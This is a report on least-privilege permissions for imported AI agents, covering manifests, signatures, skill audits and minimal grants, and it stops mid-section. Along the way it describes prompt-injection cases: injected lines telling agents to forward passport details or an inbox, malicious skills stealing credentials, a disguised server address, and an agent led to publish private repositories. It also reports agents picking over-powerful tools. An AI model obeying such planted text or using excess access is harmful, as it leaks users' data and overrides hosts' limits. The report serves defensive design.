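# Least-privilege permissions for imported agents in multi-agent systems

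## What an imported agent is and what least privilege requires

An imported agent is an AI agent that an outside supplier builds or runs and that a host admits into its own system. The host is the person or organisation that owns the system and decides what the agent may do there. An imported agent might book travel, review contracts or answer support requests, and it usually needs access to something that belongs to the host, such as a calendar, a mailbox or a budget. Under least privilege, the standard principle in computer security for deciding how much access to give, each part of a system should have only the permissions its job needs. The principle dates from the 1970s, when programmers decided in advance what a program would ask for. It still applies to AI agents but is harder to follow, because an agent decides what to ask for as it works and the host often knows little about how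 the supplier built it.

### Agents, tools and orchestrators

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent as a large language model (LLM) together with software that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, the model observes the result, and the loop repeats. A chatbot that drafts one email and stops is not an agent, because it has no loop.

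Agents act through tools, which are operations outside the model, such as querying a database or sending a message. The model only produces a structured request, and the surrounding software executes it, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. A host can therefore check a request before the operation runs. Surapani and colleagues would check harmless-looking reads as well as payments and deletions.

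The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and the version of 28 July 2026 was the latest when Granados (2026) wrote *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. Under the protocol's tool specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a natural-language description and an input schema. The agent's software fetches the list, the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the software sends the call. No person has to choose the tool. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

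A host should not rely on remote servers to reject unauthorized agents. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a measurement of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, about 41% of which exposed tools without authentication. Researchers also tested 119 servers that use OAuth, a web standard for delegating access, and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one in which two or more agents can affect what each other does or knows. Agents that never exchange messages still form a system if one writes a file to a shared folder and another reads it. Many such systems have an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task into parts and assigns them to other agents. The orchestrator's position does not make it trustworthy, and Surapani and colleagues want its proposed actions evaluated like any other agent's.

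A hypothetical company runs three agents. An orchestrator receives requests from staff and hands out the work, a mail agent reads and sends mail, and a payments agent can pay up to $5,000. None of them can search for flights, so the company imports a travel agent from an outside supplier. An employee then asks the orchestrator for a flight to Lisbon for at most $800. As the host, the company has to decide what the travel agent may see, whom it may contact and what it may cause the payments agent to spend.

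A system like this is slightly ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and found that, as of mid-2026, most had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding, where one agent often starts others to work in parallel.

### How an agent gets in

The company could install the travel agent as a package, or add a travel skill to an agent it already runs. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads and follows. According to *AgentTrap* (2026), a study of malicious skills, people often get skills from marketplaces, code repositories, shared snippets or copied installation instructions. The package may contain executable helpers, templates and service settings as well as plain text. A host can in principle read all of it before installing. But once the agent loads the skill, it works partly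 from an outsider's text, and it may already be able to read files, run scripts and use logged-in browser sessions. A skill can therefore be dangerous without any permissions of its own, because it can use those of the agent that loads it.

A supplier may instead deliver a finished agent definition, which consists of a choice of model, a set of tools and a system prompt (the standing instructions that shape the agent's behaviour in every task). Reid and colleagues describe a growing trade in such agents through products like Microsoft Copilot Studio and Amazon Bedrock Agents, and point out that organisations can now buy agents without any in-house expertise. The host may never see the system prompt. Surapani and colleagues list hidden prompts, separate memories and separate credentials among the things a sub-agent can bring into a system. A host that imports the travel agent this way can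 watch what it does to the company's calendar but may not be able to read its instructions, which might favour one airline.

The travel agent may instead stay on the supplier's servers and accept tasks over the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A). *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the exchange. The remote agent publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address that lists the agent's identity, abilities, network addresses and authentication method. The company's orchestrator reads the card, sends a task, tracks its status and receives an artifact, which here would be a booking or a list of fares. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the host does not learn its model, memory, tools or plan.

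MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, while A2A covers how one agent delegates work to another, which the A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* describes as communication between peers. One booking may well involve both, since the remote travel agent will probably call its own MCP servers, which the company never sees. Google published A2A in April 2025, and Ghumare counts more than 150 organisations that now support it, so a host can expect to encounter agents through A2A often.

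### The principle and its two companions

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic statement of least privilege, that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Least privilege depends heavily on two of the paper's other design principles. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses any access that has not been explicitly permitted.

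If one of these is missing, an agent can reach data it was not meant to have. Suppose the company lets the travel agent read one employee's calendar. If the calendar service checks only the first read, the agent can then read other calendars, because nothing enforces the limit after that. If the service checks every read but allows anything that no rule forbids, the agent can open a shared drive that the author of the rules forgot about.

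Four terms need separating here, since people often use them interchangeably and a host can get one right and another badly wrong.

| Term | Meaning | In the Lisbon example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission | An authorised operation on a particular resource | Reading the employee's calendar |
| Grant | A decision that gives an agent one or more permissions, usually with conditions | The travel agent may read that calendar while it works on the Lisbon task |
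| Credential | The token or key with which an agent exercises a grant | A token that the calendar service accepts |
| Effective authority | Everything an agent can cause to happen, directly or through tools and credentials within its reach | Reading the calendar, plus whatever the mail and payments agents will do at its request |

A credential often allows more than the grant behind it. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack authority for a specific request. In Wei and Xiong's example, a policy allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the matching credential allows it to send mail generally. The mail service checks only that the token is valid, so nothing enforces the original restriction. For the Lisbon flight, the employee sets a limit of $800, but the payments agent's credential might allow up to $5,000. The agent could then spend $4,200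 more than the employee authorized.

Effective authority is harder to see than the other three because it depends on other agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot open sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access to it. An agent's reach also depends on what the agents it can influence will do. A reviewer who checks permissions one at a time can miss both. If the payments agent acts on messages from the travel agent, the travel agent can spend money even without a payment permission of its own.

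### Ambient authority

Much of the excess comes from ambient authority, which is authority that a program can use without presenting it for a particular request. A program running in someone's logged-in session can typically open any file that person can open. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) finds this pattern in the software around coding agents, where shell commands, outgoing network connections and the credentials in environment variables (settings that a program inherits from the session that starts it) all operate under one identity. If the company installed a fare-search skill in such a setting, the skill could read a payment key in those variables even though no one had decided to give it access to payments.

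The classic alternative is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to access the object it names. The program has to present the ticket with each request, so the request carries only the authority that ticket grants. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) connects the lack of this limit to the confused deputy problem, in which someone with less authority induces a program to misuse its greater authority.

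*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that agent protocols carry capabilities of this kind instead of ambient credentials. Each would specify the resource, the allowed operation, any limits on values, an expiry time, any required approval and whether the holder may pass it on. A capability for the Lisbon fare would include the $800 limit, so an agent using it could not draw on the payments agent's larger allowance.

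### Why agents strain the principle

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an Android app generally does a fixed set of things. Its developer can list the permissions it needs, and an analyst can read the code to check whether it needs them. An agent's task, by contrast, is stated in ordinary language and can change, so the analyst has no fixed program to check.

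Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where developers track their work, to report that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right policy changes. The host could wipe the agent's context and derive a fresh policy, which is secure but discards useful work. Or it could keep the context and derive the new policy while the context contains untrusted text from the web page. They leave this as an open research problem.

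Wei and Xiong place the difficulty earlier, in the agent's choice of plan. They write that agents "choose what to request", and two plans for the same goal can need very different authority. An agent might draft a report locally from approved records or send those records to a hosted analysis service. A host could grant only the minimum needed to use the service and still grant too much, because the local plan needed no disclosure. Likewise, the travel agent could search for fares with two dates and a destination, or upload the employee's whole calendar to a service that suggests convenient flights. Least privilege has to apply to the choice between those plans as well as to the individual calls.

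Agents do not reliably choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 LLM agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose a more powerful tool than the task needed in over 30% of cases. The paper also questions the obvious remedy of starting with narrow permissions and having a person approve each extension, because people who want to get on with their work are likely to approve broad increases.

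The difference is mostly in the unit to which the principle applies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) restates least privilege for agents as the minimum permissions needed for the current task and context, adjusted as the task develops. Any escalation should need explicit authorisation, and an agent should not inherit it from the permissions the host assigned at deployment. By that standard, the travel agent should have access to the calendar only while someone needs a flight.

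### Poor, malicious or hijacked

The host of an imported agent also has to plan for not knowing whether the agent is good at its job. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes a hypothetical planning agent that delegates a contract review to an agent advertising that skill. The reviewer runs on a smaller, cheaper model, which writes fluent legal prose but doesn't reliably track which party indemnifies which, and the planner includes the review in the final document. Testing helps, but it is expensive to do well and doesn't guarantee later performance, since the provider can swap the model without changing the advertisement. A similarly unreliable travel agent might book the wrong month, or buy the same ticket twice after a timeout.

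The agent may also be malicious. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes the ClawHavoc campaign, in which attackers planted hundreds of harmful skills on ClawHub, a source of add-ons for the OpenClaw agent. The skills looked like ordinary wallet, trading and productivity tools, but once installed or run, they could steal credentials, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents. A manifest, the supplier's list of the permissions an agent needs, offers little protection if the supplier lies.

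Even if the supplier is honest and competent, the agent may fall victim to prompt injection, in which it wrongly treats text in a web page, document or message as an instruction. A page of Lisbon fares could contain a line telling agents to forward the traveller's passport details to some address. Wei and Xiong describe the attack as data attempting to act as authority.

Tool documentation is supposed to change an agent's behaviour, and a good agent adjusts its work to what it finds, so making agents ignore everything they read would not fix this problem. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, whether text prompts a useful adjustment or an attack depends on where it came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor means of establishing the source. Training a model to refuse unauthorised access helps, but a model that correctly refuses 99% of the time still fails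 1% of the time, and attackers can search for the inputs that make it fail.

A host usually cannot tell in time which of these problems it has, because in each case it receives an improper request from an agent with a valid credential. The grant therefore has to limit the damage whatever the cause, and it has to be applied by an enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or refuses each action. An $800 limit holds whether the agent misread a price, the supplier planned a theft or a web page supplied the instruction. It does not stop the agent from buying a useless $800 ticket, so the quality of the work has to be handled by measures other than least privilege.

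### How far the host's control reaches

How much of this a host can arrange alone depends on who governs the other agents. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds the agents in an interaction.

Under singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions and controls the systems the agents run on. Trust depends on knowing where each agent came from. An imported agent can fit this arrangement. Where a vendor runs the agent or its model but the organisation keeps authority over the system, Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and the organisation as jointly deploying one agent. If the company installs the travel package on its own machines, it can set every permission, record every action and switch the agent off.

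Under federated governance, each organisation governs its own agents under a shared set of rules, which the organisations negotiate among themselves or accept from a mediating party such as a marketplace. Suppose the travel agent runs on its supplier's servers, and the supplier and the host have joined the same booking platform. The host still decides what its own orchestrator, mail agent and payments agent will do at the travel agent's request, and what data leaves its systems. The host cannot change what the travel agent may do on the supplier's side, so there it relies on the contract or the platform's terms.

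No central authority governs an open environment. Distrust is the default between agents, and a host should contain and verify every interaction. If the orchestrator finds a travel agent on the open web, there may be no contract to invoke and no platform to complain to. The company still controls which facts its agents disclose, which credentials they hand over, what evidence of a booking they accept before paying, and whether they deal with this agent at all.

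A host can also be wrong about which tier it is in. Reid and colleagues warn that a system designed for a human counterparty gains an ungoverned agent as soon as that counterparty starts using one. The company's mail agent might write to an airline's service desk for months before the airline's own agent starts replying. The company's controls then have to work against an agent it never decided to deal with, even though nothing has changed on its side.

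## What an imported agent declares and how the host checks it

The travel agent comes as a package with a manifest that lists six permissions: read the calendar, read mail, send mail, browse the web, pay, and write files. Before giving it any work, the company can read that list, find out who published the package, compare the list with the code and with the agent's behaviour in a test, and remove any permissions that look excessive. If the supplier runs the agent on its own servers, the company can do all of this except inspect the code.

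A manifest limits nothing by itself. Something outside the agent has to enforce it, and neither MCP nor the common skill format requires that.

### What a manifest can express

Android phones have long required apps to list their permissions, and two proposals from 2026 adapt the idea to agents. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) designed AgentManifest, a small structured text file for MCP servers that contains an English description of the server's purpose and a list of capabilities from a fixed vocabulary. To build the vocabulary, they collected 16 uses of agents from the research literature and matched each to Android's permissions. They dropped items that made sense only on a phone, such as body sensors, and added desktop items such as environment variables. The vocabulary covers files, the operating system, the network, peripherals such as cameras, and a few extras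 such as location and the clipboard.

The manifest's entries are deliberately general, and the user narrows them when the server starts. For example, the user approves a particular directory for a server that declares it reads files, or a particular address for one that declares network access. AgentBound stops the run if the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest leaves out.

Limiting network access to specific addresses can stop attacks that a general network permission would allow. Bühler and colleagues describe a malicious "Google Maps" server whose code assembles a numeric internet address from character codes and contacts it instead of Google. A manifest for this server could truthfully declare network access, so only the concrete address shows that something is wrong. AgentBound's sandbox blocked the attack because it allowed connections only to Google's address.

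Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *SkillGuard* that a manifest for servers leaves out much of what a skill does. A skill puts instructions into the agent's context, which can change what the agent does before it calls any tool. Their manifest therefore belongs to the skill and includes permissions for loading outside text into the context, starting sub-agents and changing the agent's own permission settings. Each permission has a protection level. For example, reading source code is "normal", deleting files is "dangerous" and using the camera is "system", a level for the most sensitive operations.

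| | AgentManifest | SkillGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the manifest describes | An MCP server | A skill |
| Vocabulary | Capabilities in five categories | Permissions over 21 kinds of object in eight groups |
| Passwords and keys | Only through environment variables or files | A group of their own |
| Loaded instructions and sub-agents | No entry | Separate entries |
| What an entry can specify | That the server needs the capability | Allow, ask the user, or deny |
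| How an entry becomes narrower | A directory or address, usually chosen at start-up | Conditions in the manifest, such as a folder or forbidden commands |

To test their vocabulary, Pan and colleagues read 1,260 skills from a public marketplace and noted every instruction for an agent to use a resource. Of the 1,408 resource mentions, 1,407 fitted an existing entry. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a vocabulary with an entry for "external API" (any outside service a program can call) will cover almost anything.

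The travel agent, for example, would normally use web services to read a calendar, read mail, send mail and make payments. AgentManifest would record all four as outgoing network access, and SkillGuard would record them as web requests or external API calls. Neither vocabulary has a term for purchases. A host that wants to allow calendar access and forbid payment has to write its own, more specific entries, as the company's example manifest does.

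A skill can misuse permissions that its manifest declares, as Pan and colleagues found in their own tests. One attack added an instruction to a mail skill to forward every message in the inbox to a particular address, supposedly for monitoring. Forwarding needs the same two permissions as ordinary sending, and the manifest already declared both, so SkillGuard had no basis for intervening. They suggest also listing the permitted web domains, which would stop a skill from contacting an unfamiliar server but not from misusing an approved mail service. Wei and Xiong similarly note that a permission to send mail doesn't specify "which mail".

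Even so, an honest manifest can stop some attacks. Pan and colleagues took 50 skills from SkillInject, a public benchmark that pairs clean skills with versions containing malicious instructions. They wrote manifests for the clean skills and ran the malicious versions on three coding agents. With SkillGuard enforcing the manifests, the success rate of attacks that blended into the skill fell from 35.3% to 20.7%, and that of more obvious attacks fell from 36.7% to 18.0%. The agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks, 80.6% instead of 87.1%. The test automatically approved every declared permission that required a user's consent, so an attentive user might have stopped more attacks. But the researchers wrote these manifests, and a malicious supplier would write one more favorable to its attack.

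### The skill format's pre-approval field

Most skills use neither manifest. A skill's main file, SKILL.md, opens with a short header that must contain a name and a description and may also contain an `allowed-tools` field. In a blog post on the newly published specification, Willison (2025) quotes its example value, `Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read`, which names two command-line programs and the tool for reading files.

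*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the specification defines the field as a list of pre-approved tools, although the field's name suggests that the skill may use only those tools. In at least one major agent, listing a tool removes its confirmation prompt and leaves every other tool available. If a travel skill lists the shell, the agent can run commands without asking anyone. If the skill lists only file reading, the agent can still run commands on the skill's instructions, though it may have to ask first.

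The field's effect also depends on the software that loads the skill. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the specification calls the field experimental and doesn't provide for its enforcement. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies the field when it authorises tools, but Anthropic's kit for building agents doesn't read it.

ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024, had stricter controls than later formats. A plugin could perform only the operations in its manifest, and OpenAI reviewed each plugin before publication. Li and colleagues know of no other widely used extension system whose manifest limited extensions to a declared, reviewable set of actions. Plugins were hard to write and few people used them, and later formats dropped much of this control to make extensions easier to write.

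A company that imports a travel skill should treat `allowed-tools` as a request for fewer permission prompts. It can delete the field, though this causes more interruptions, and set the actual limits elsewhere.

### What a signature proves

A valid digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed this file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the manifest is accurate or that the signer is honest. The host also needs reason to believe that the key belongs to the travel supplier.

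Li and colleagues write that no skill marketplace ties publication to a verified identity, so an attacker can publish under any name. An attacker can also take over a real supplier's account and inherit its users. They cite a July 2026 campaign that collected login keys and cloud credentials from developers' machines and reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

A skill's popularity doesn't show that it is safe either. Pandey and colleagues found no evidence on one marketplace that skills with more stars were less likely to be malicious. On both marketplaces they studied, more popular skills tended to carry somewhat more risk, probably because they do more.

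With a remote agent, the host usually starts from the Agent Card, which the supplier publishes under A2A and can sign. Wei and Xiong point out that a signed card establishes who a peer claims to be but doesn't limit the authority that another agent passes to it. If the travel supplier's card advertises flight booking and has a valid signature, the company's orchestrator could still give the agent a token for the whole mailbox.

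Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose an identity card that does include a bound. It ties an agent's identity to four things, each under a different party's control:

- the developer, through a signing key
- the code package, through a digest (a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes)
- the operator who deployed the agent, through a verified login
- the deployment context, such as the customer account and region

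Ordinary credentials usually cover only one of these. A website's certificate, for instance, ties a key to a domain name but doesn't identify who wrote the code behind it. Under InterSAGE, someone who stole the operator's login still couldn't pass off different code as the original, because they would need a matching digest and the developer's signature.

The card also contains a maximum capability set, the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use. A central registry signs it. Skills and tools have their own signed manifests, and a host checks who issued each one, whether it belongs to this agent and whether its permissions fit inside the maximum. When two agents start working together, the session's permissions are those that both sides' limits allow.

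InterSAGE is a design, and Zou and colleagues leave benchmarks and deployment experience to later papers. A host using it would still need to do checks of its own. The registry checks that the requested maximum lies within what the developer declared, so a supplier that declares six permissions can get a valid card for all six. The digest records the code the registry had when it issued the card, so a company that deals with a remote server would still need evidence that the server runs that code.

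### Whether the supplier's servers check their callers

A supplier can prove its identity and still let anyone use its tools. This matters to the company because the travel agent will probably rely on MCP servers, which may hold employees' travel dates or passport details.

The main evidence comes from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), cited by Wei and Xiong, which found that 40.55% of 7,973 live servers exposed their tools without authentication. The researchers also checked 119 servers with OAuth for nine kinds of flaw and found at least one flaw in every server. Wei and Xiong give the total as 325. The researchers could test only those 119, so the result may not hold for all servers with OAuth, but finding flaws in every one is unlikely to be due to chance.

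*Exposed by Design* (2026), a scan from August, found that 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 40.55%, because some of the 380 used fixed tokens or keys instead. In the cases the researchers reported to developers, the tokens were often predictable or empty. Across a wider pool of 640 servers, the researchers counted 687 tools that offered operating-system command execution without authentication.

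A server that requires no login isn't always a problem. A login adds little if the server only looks up public fares, but if it stores bookings, anyone who finds the address may be able to read or change them. The company can ask the supplier which servers its agent uses and, with the supplier's permission, test whether they accept calls without a credential.

### Comparing the manifest with the code

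Where the host has the source code, it can generate its own manifest and compare it with the supplier's. Bühler and colleagues built a tool that generates manifests in two stages. A small language model reads the code and documentation five times and drafts a manifest each time, with a reason for every capability. A larger model then merges the drafts and can check them against the code. Running this on 296 popular MCP servers, once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's, cost $99.25 in total, so hosts can afford to use it.

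They tested the results in two ways, first by sending generated manifests to the developers of 96 servers. About three-quarters never replied. The published accuracy of 80.9% works out to 17 manifests accepted and 4 rejected. The objections were useful. One developer wanted access limited to the exact environment variables the server uses. Another said the server never read local files, so the file permission was unnecessary.

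In the closer test, two of the researchers each spent about eight hours writing manifests by hand for 24 servers. With 17 capabilities to judge for each of the 48 servers, this gave 816 judgements, and the generated manifests matched 787 of them, or 96.4%. The handwritten and generated manifests were identical for 28 servers. They differed most for a server called Clerk, where four capabilities did not match. Across the 29 mismatches, the generator left out 23 capabilities and added 6.

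The 96.4% probably overstates the tool's accuracy. Most servers need only a few of the 17 capabilities, so many of the judgements are easy, such as agreeing that a database server doesn't need a microphone. Across the 296 servers, the four most common capabilities add up to about three per server. If the 48 servers were similar, they needed perhaps 150 capabilities in total, and the generator's 23 omissions were roughly one in seven of those. Bühler and colleagues report a recall (the share of needed capabilities that the tool found) of 0.96. With 23 omissions, that would imply about 12 needed capabilities per server, so they presumably averaged recall in some other way.

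If the host enforces the generated list, leaving out a capability the agent needs is a better error than including one it doesn't need. The agent fails at something and somebody notices, whereas an unnecessary capability can go unnoticed for years. Omissions do more harm when the host uses the list to judge a supplier, because they make a capability the supplier honestly declared look unnecessary. If the travel agent's supplier requests file writing and the generated manifest lacks it, the company has a reason to ask about it but doesn't yet have proof that the supplier asked for too much.

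Inspecting code can also miss malicious behavior. The test used the servers with the most stars on GitHub, whose developers were presumably not trying to deceive anyone. A hostile supplier can disguise an address, as the fake Google Maps server did, or have a script download its real instructions later.

### Comparing it with what the agent does

In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran skills and checked their actions against the user's request. They give the example of a real skill called "deep-work", whose stated purpose is to track periods of concentrated work and chart them. When a user asks for a chart of the last seven days, the skill should read local records and draw it, but its instructions also tell the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram and to collect network settings and command history for transmission.

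In their definition, an action is over-privileged for a given request if the request doesn't authorise it or the task doesn't need it. They write this as:

over-privileged = not authorised, or unnecessary

An action is unnecessary if the agent can skip it and still carry out the main steps of the task and achieve the user's goal. This definition applies only to actions that matter for security, such as reading sensitive data, sending data out, running commands or making lasting changes. Whether an action is necessary depends on the request. For example, sending a report to Telegram is necessary if the user asked for it.

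SkillScope applies the definition in several steps:

1. It maps the skill's written instructions and its scripts into one graph of actions, with links that show which action leads to which.
2. A language model compares each action with the skill's stated purpose and keeps the doubtful ones.
3. For each doubtful action, the system writes user requests that should lead the agent to it.
4. It runs each request twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once with the action removed or disabled.
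5. A model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still did the job.

Wu and colleagues ran this on 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. They found doubtful actions in 8,328 and confirmed over-privilege in 6,590, just under 10%. The main pattern was running commands or other operations beyond the task in 55% of the confirmed skills, and collecting or sending too much data in the other 45%. More than three-quarters of the confirmed skills had the problem only in their written instructions, so a host that scans only the scripts would miss most of these cases.

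The count looks fairly reliable. Human reviewers checked a sample of 300 confirmed skills and agreed with about 94% of the verdicts, after weighting. On a separate set of 200 skills that the researchers had labelled by hand, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. It can still miss behaviour that appears neither in the files nor in the test runs, such as an attack through a compromised software library. "Unnecessary" is also a broad category, which could include a backup copy that the user never asked for, even if most users would be glad of it.

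SkillScope also generated 16,743 user requests designed to reach doubtful actions, and 7,033 of them (42%) triggered an over-privileged action. Because the requests were designed this way, that percentage is a poor guide to how often such actions occur in everyday use.

### Why skills declare too little and phone apps ask for too much

SkillScope found skills that do more than the task needs, which resembles the familiar problem with phone apps. In an October 2026 study, Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces and found what seems to be the opposite problem, with skills tending to declare less than they can do.

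A language model read every file in each listing and recorded which capabilities the contents supported. Half the listings showed evidence that they could run shell commands, about a third could read files, 31% could use the network, and 13% could reach credentials. The researchers then compared these capabilities with the `allowed-tools` field. Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, only 770 listed any tools. Among those 770:

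| Comparison with the contents | Listings |
| --- | --- |
| Declared too little only | 300 |
| Declared too much only | 147 |
| Too little in one respect, too much in another | 157 |
| Matched | 166 |

Overall, 59% declared too little and 39% declared too much; some did both. Authors most often left out shell commands and network access, and most often over-declared file reading. The format has no checkable way to declare access to credentials, so the study excluded credentials from the comparison.

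Earlier research on phone apps, browser extensions and voice assistants found that developers mostly ask for more permissions than they need. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference between these platforms and skills to enforcement. A phone blocks an app from using a permission it never requested, so asking for too little breaks the app, while asking for too much usually has no consequences for the developer. The skill field doesn't block anything, so a skill still works if its author leaves the field empty.

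The two skill studies are compatible because they measure different gaps. Pandey and colleagues compared what a skill declares with what it can do, while Wu and colleagues compared what it does with what the user's task requires. One skill can have both gaps. Suppose an employee asks a travel skill to compare fares. The skill's header lists only file reading, but its script uploads the employee's calendar to a server. The skill has used network access it didn't declare and done more than the task required. Phone apps and skills both end up with more access than the job needs, but phone apps declare the excess.

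This suggests that if hosts start to enforce manifests for agents, suppliers will have the same reason as phone developers to ask for everything they might want, and hosts will have to worry more about padded lists than incomplete ones.

The numbers from Pandey and colleagues call for more caution than the explanation. Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, the company that builds and runs the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated it. The rate of under-declaration was 88% on one marketplace and 31% on the other, so the combined 59% depends heavily on the share of listings from each. Finding a capability in a listing's files also doesn't prove that the listing uses it, and only about one listing in twelve ran a shell command during its single test run. Still, the test runs also showed under-declaration. Of the listings that made a declaration, 91 used a capability that the field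 can express, and 54 of those used one that they hadn't declared.

Among the listings with the highest exposure, meaning those that could do the most damage if something went wrong, 1,306 showed no sign of malice and 315 did. A host that screens imports only for malware would admit about four out of five of these listings.

### Striking out the excess

When the host finds an unnecessary action, it can change the skill or withhold the permission. SkillScope changes the skill by putting the action behind a condition, so "deep-work" would send its report to Telegram only if the user asked for that. In tests, this cut over-privileged actions by 88.56%, and the agents still completed every legitimate task evaluated. However, the condition is partly an instruction in SKILL.md, and the agent's own model determines whether it applies. That may be enough if the supplier is careless, but the company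 should withhold the permission if the supplier is hostile.

For the travel agent, the company can question most of the manifest without knowing anything about the Lisbon trip.

| Declared permission | What the company can ask before any task | Provisional decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read calendar | Whose calendar, and does the agent need the contents of meetings or only free and busy times? | Hold until there is a task, then limit |
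| Read mail | What in a mailbox does a fare search need? | Strike out |
| Send mail | Why can't the existing mail agent send the confirmation? | Strike out |
| Browse the web | Which sites does the agent use? | Keep, limited to named sites |
| Pay | Why can't the existing payments agent pay? | Strike out |
| Write files | What does it write, and could it return the itinerary as a message instead? | Strike out unless the supplier gives a reason |

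Two of the deletions make sense because the company already has a mail agent and a payments agent, and giving a second agent the same powers would add risk for little gain. The travel agent may still be able to spend money, though, by asking the payments agent to do it.

Permission to read mail is riskier when combined with permission to browse. If an agent can read private messages, take in text from unknown web pages and send data out, a malicious instruction on one of those pages could make it leak the mailbox. Pandey and colleagues found 628 listings with this combination. A reviewer who checks the six permissions one at a time could approve both without noticing the combined risk.

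The supplier may have good reasons for requesting this access. Perhaps the agent reads mail to find airline loyalty numbers, or writes files to save boarding passes. The company can then supply the loyalty number itself, or allow writing to a single folder. The need for calendar access is harder to settle in advance, because the agent may not need it if the employee gives exact dates for Lisbon.

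## Working out the smallest grant that completes the task

To work out the smallest grant for the Lisbon trip, the company has to do more than remove permissions that look excessive. It has to identify the operations the trip needs, then find permissions that cover them while allowing as little else as possible. Software can do the second step quickly and exactly, but the first depends on the travel agent's plan, which the agent may not have made yet.

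### The minimal-grant problem

Suppose a task needs a set of operations T, such as listing the issues in a code repository and reading each one. The platform offers a set of permissions. Each permission p authorises a set of operations M(p) and has a weight w(p), a number that the host sets higher for permissions it considers more dangerous. A grant F is any selection from these permissions. The host wants the F that solves:

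minimise Σ w(p), summed over every permission p in F

subject to: for every operation in T, at least one permission p in F has that operation in M(p)

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) writes this as an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Each permission gets a variable that equals 1 if the host grants it and 0 if not. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) uses "authority footprint" to mean everything that a grant lets its holder do. The footprint is usually larger than T, and an attacker who takes over the agent can use the extra authority.

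The host has to choose the weights, and there is no standard way to do it. MiniScope's default weight is the number of API methods (the individual operations a service offers to programs) that a permission authorises. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* suggests 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or permissions). On that scale, reading a public timetable has the same weight as reading the payroll. The paper deals with sensitive data separately, by forbidding certain combinations of permissions.

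The same paper gives an example of a real grant far larger than the minimum. A coding assistant connects to GitHub through GitHub's MCP server, and the user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository. The assistant needs two read-only tools. If the user logs in with a classic access token with the broad `repo` permission, the assistant gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and they work in every repository the user can access. If the user has ten repositories, the token weighs 10 × (1 + 3) = 40, counting only reading and writing, while read access to the one repository weighs 1.

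Attackers can exploit that excess. According to a report the paper cites, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. One of GitHub's fine-grained tokens, limited to reading the public repository, would have prevented the attack. Such excess seems to be normal on GitHub. Another study the paper cites found that 99.8% of 447,000 workflows, the automated jobs that run on the site, had more privilege than they needed.

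### Operations nobody knows yet

The fine-grained token works until the user's next request. Fixing a failing build requires write access to the code, and the task after that may require access to a different repository.

T can also change within a single task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent only needs to find that email. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent now needs to read those emails and post to Slack. One of them contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The legitimate request to use Slack and the injected request to send mail both arrive as email text after the task has started.

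A solver finds the smallest grant for the plan it is given, but a different plan might need less access. If a travel-booking agent plans to look up an employee's loyalty number in their mailbox, the solver will find the narrowest permission for reading mail, even though the agent wouldn't need to read mail if the company supplied the number.

### Permissions that come in bundles

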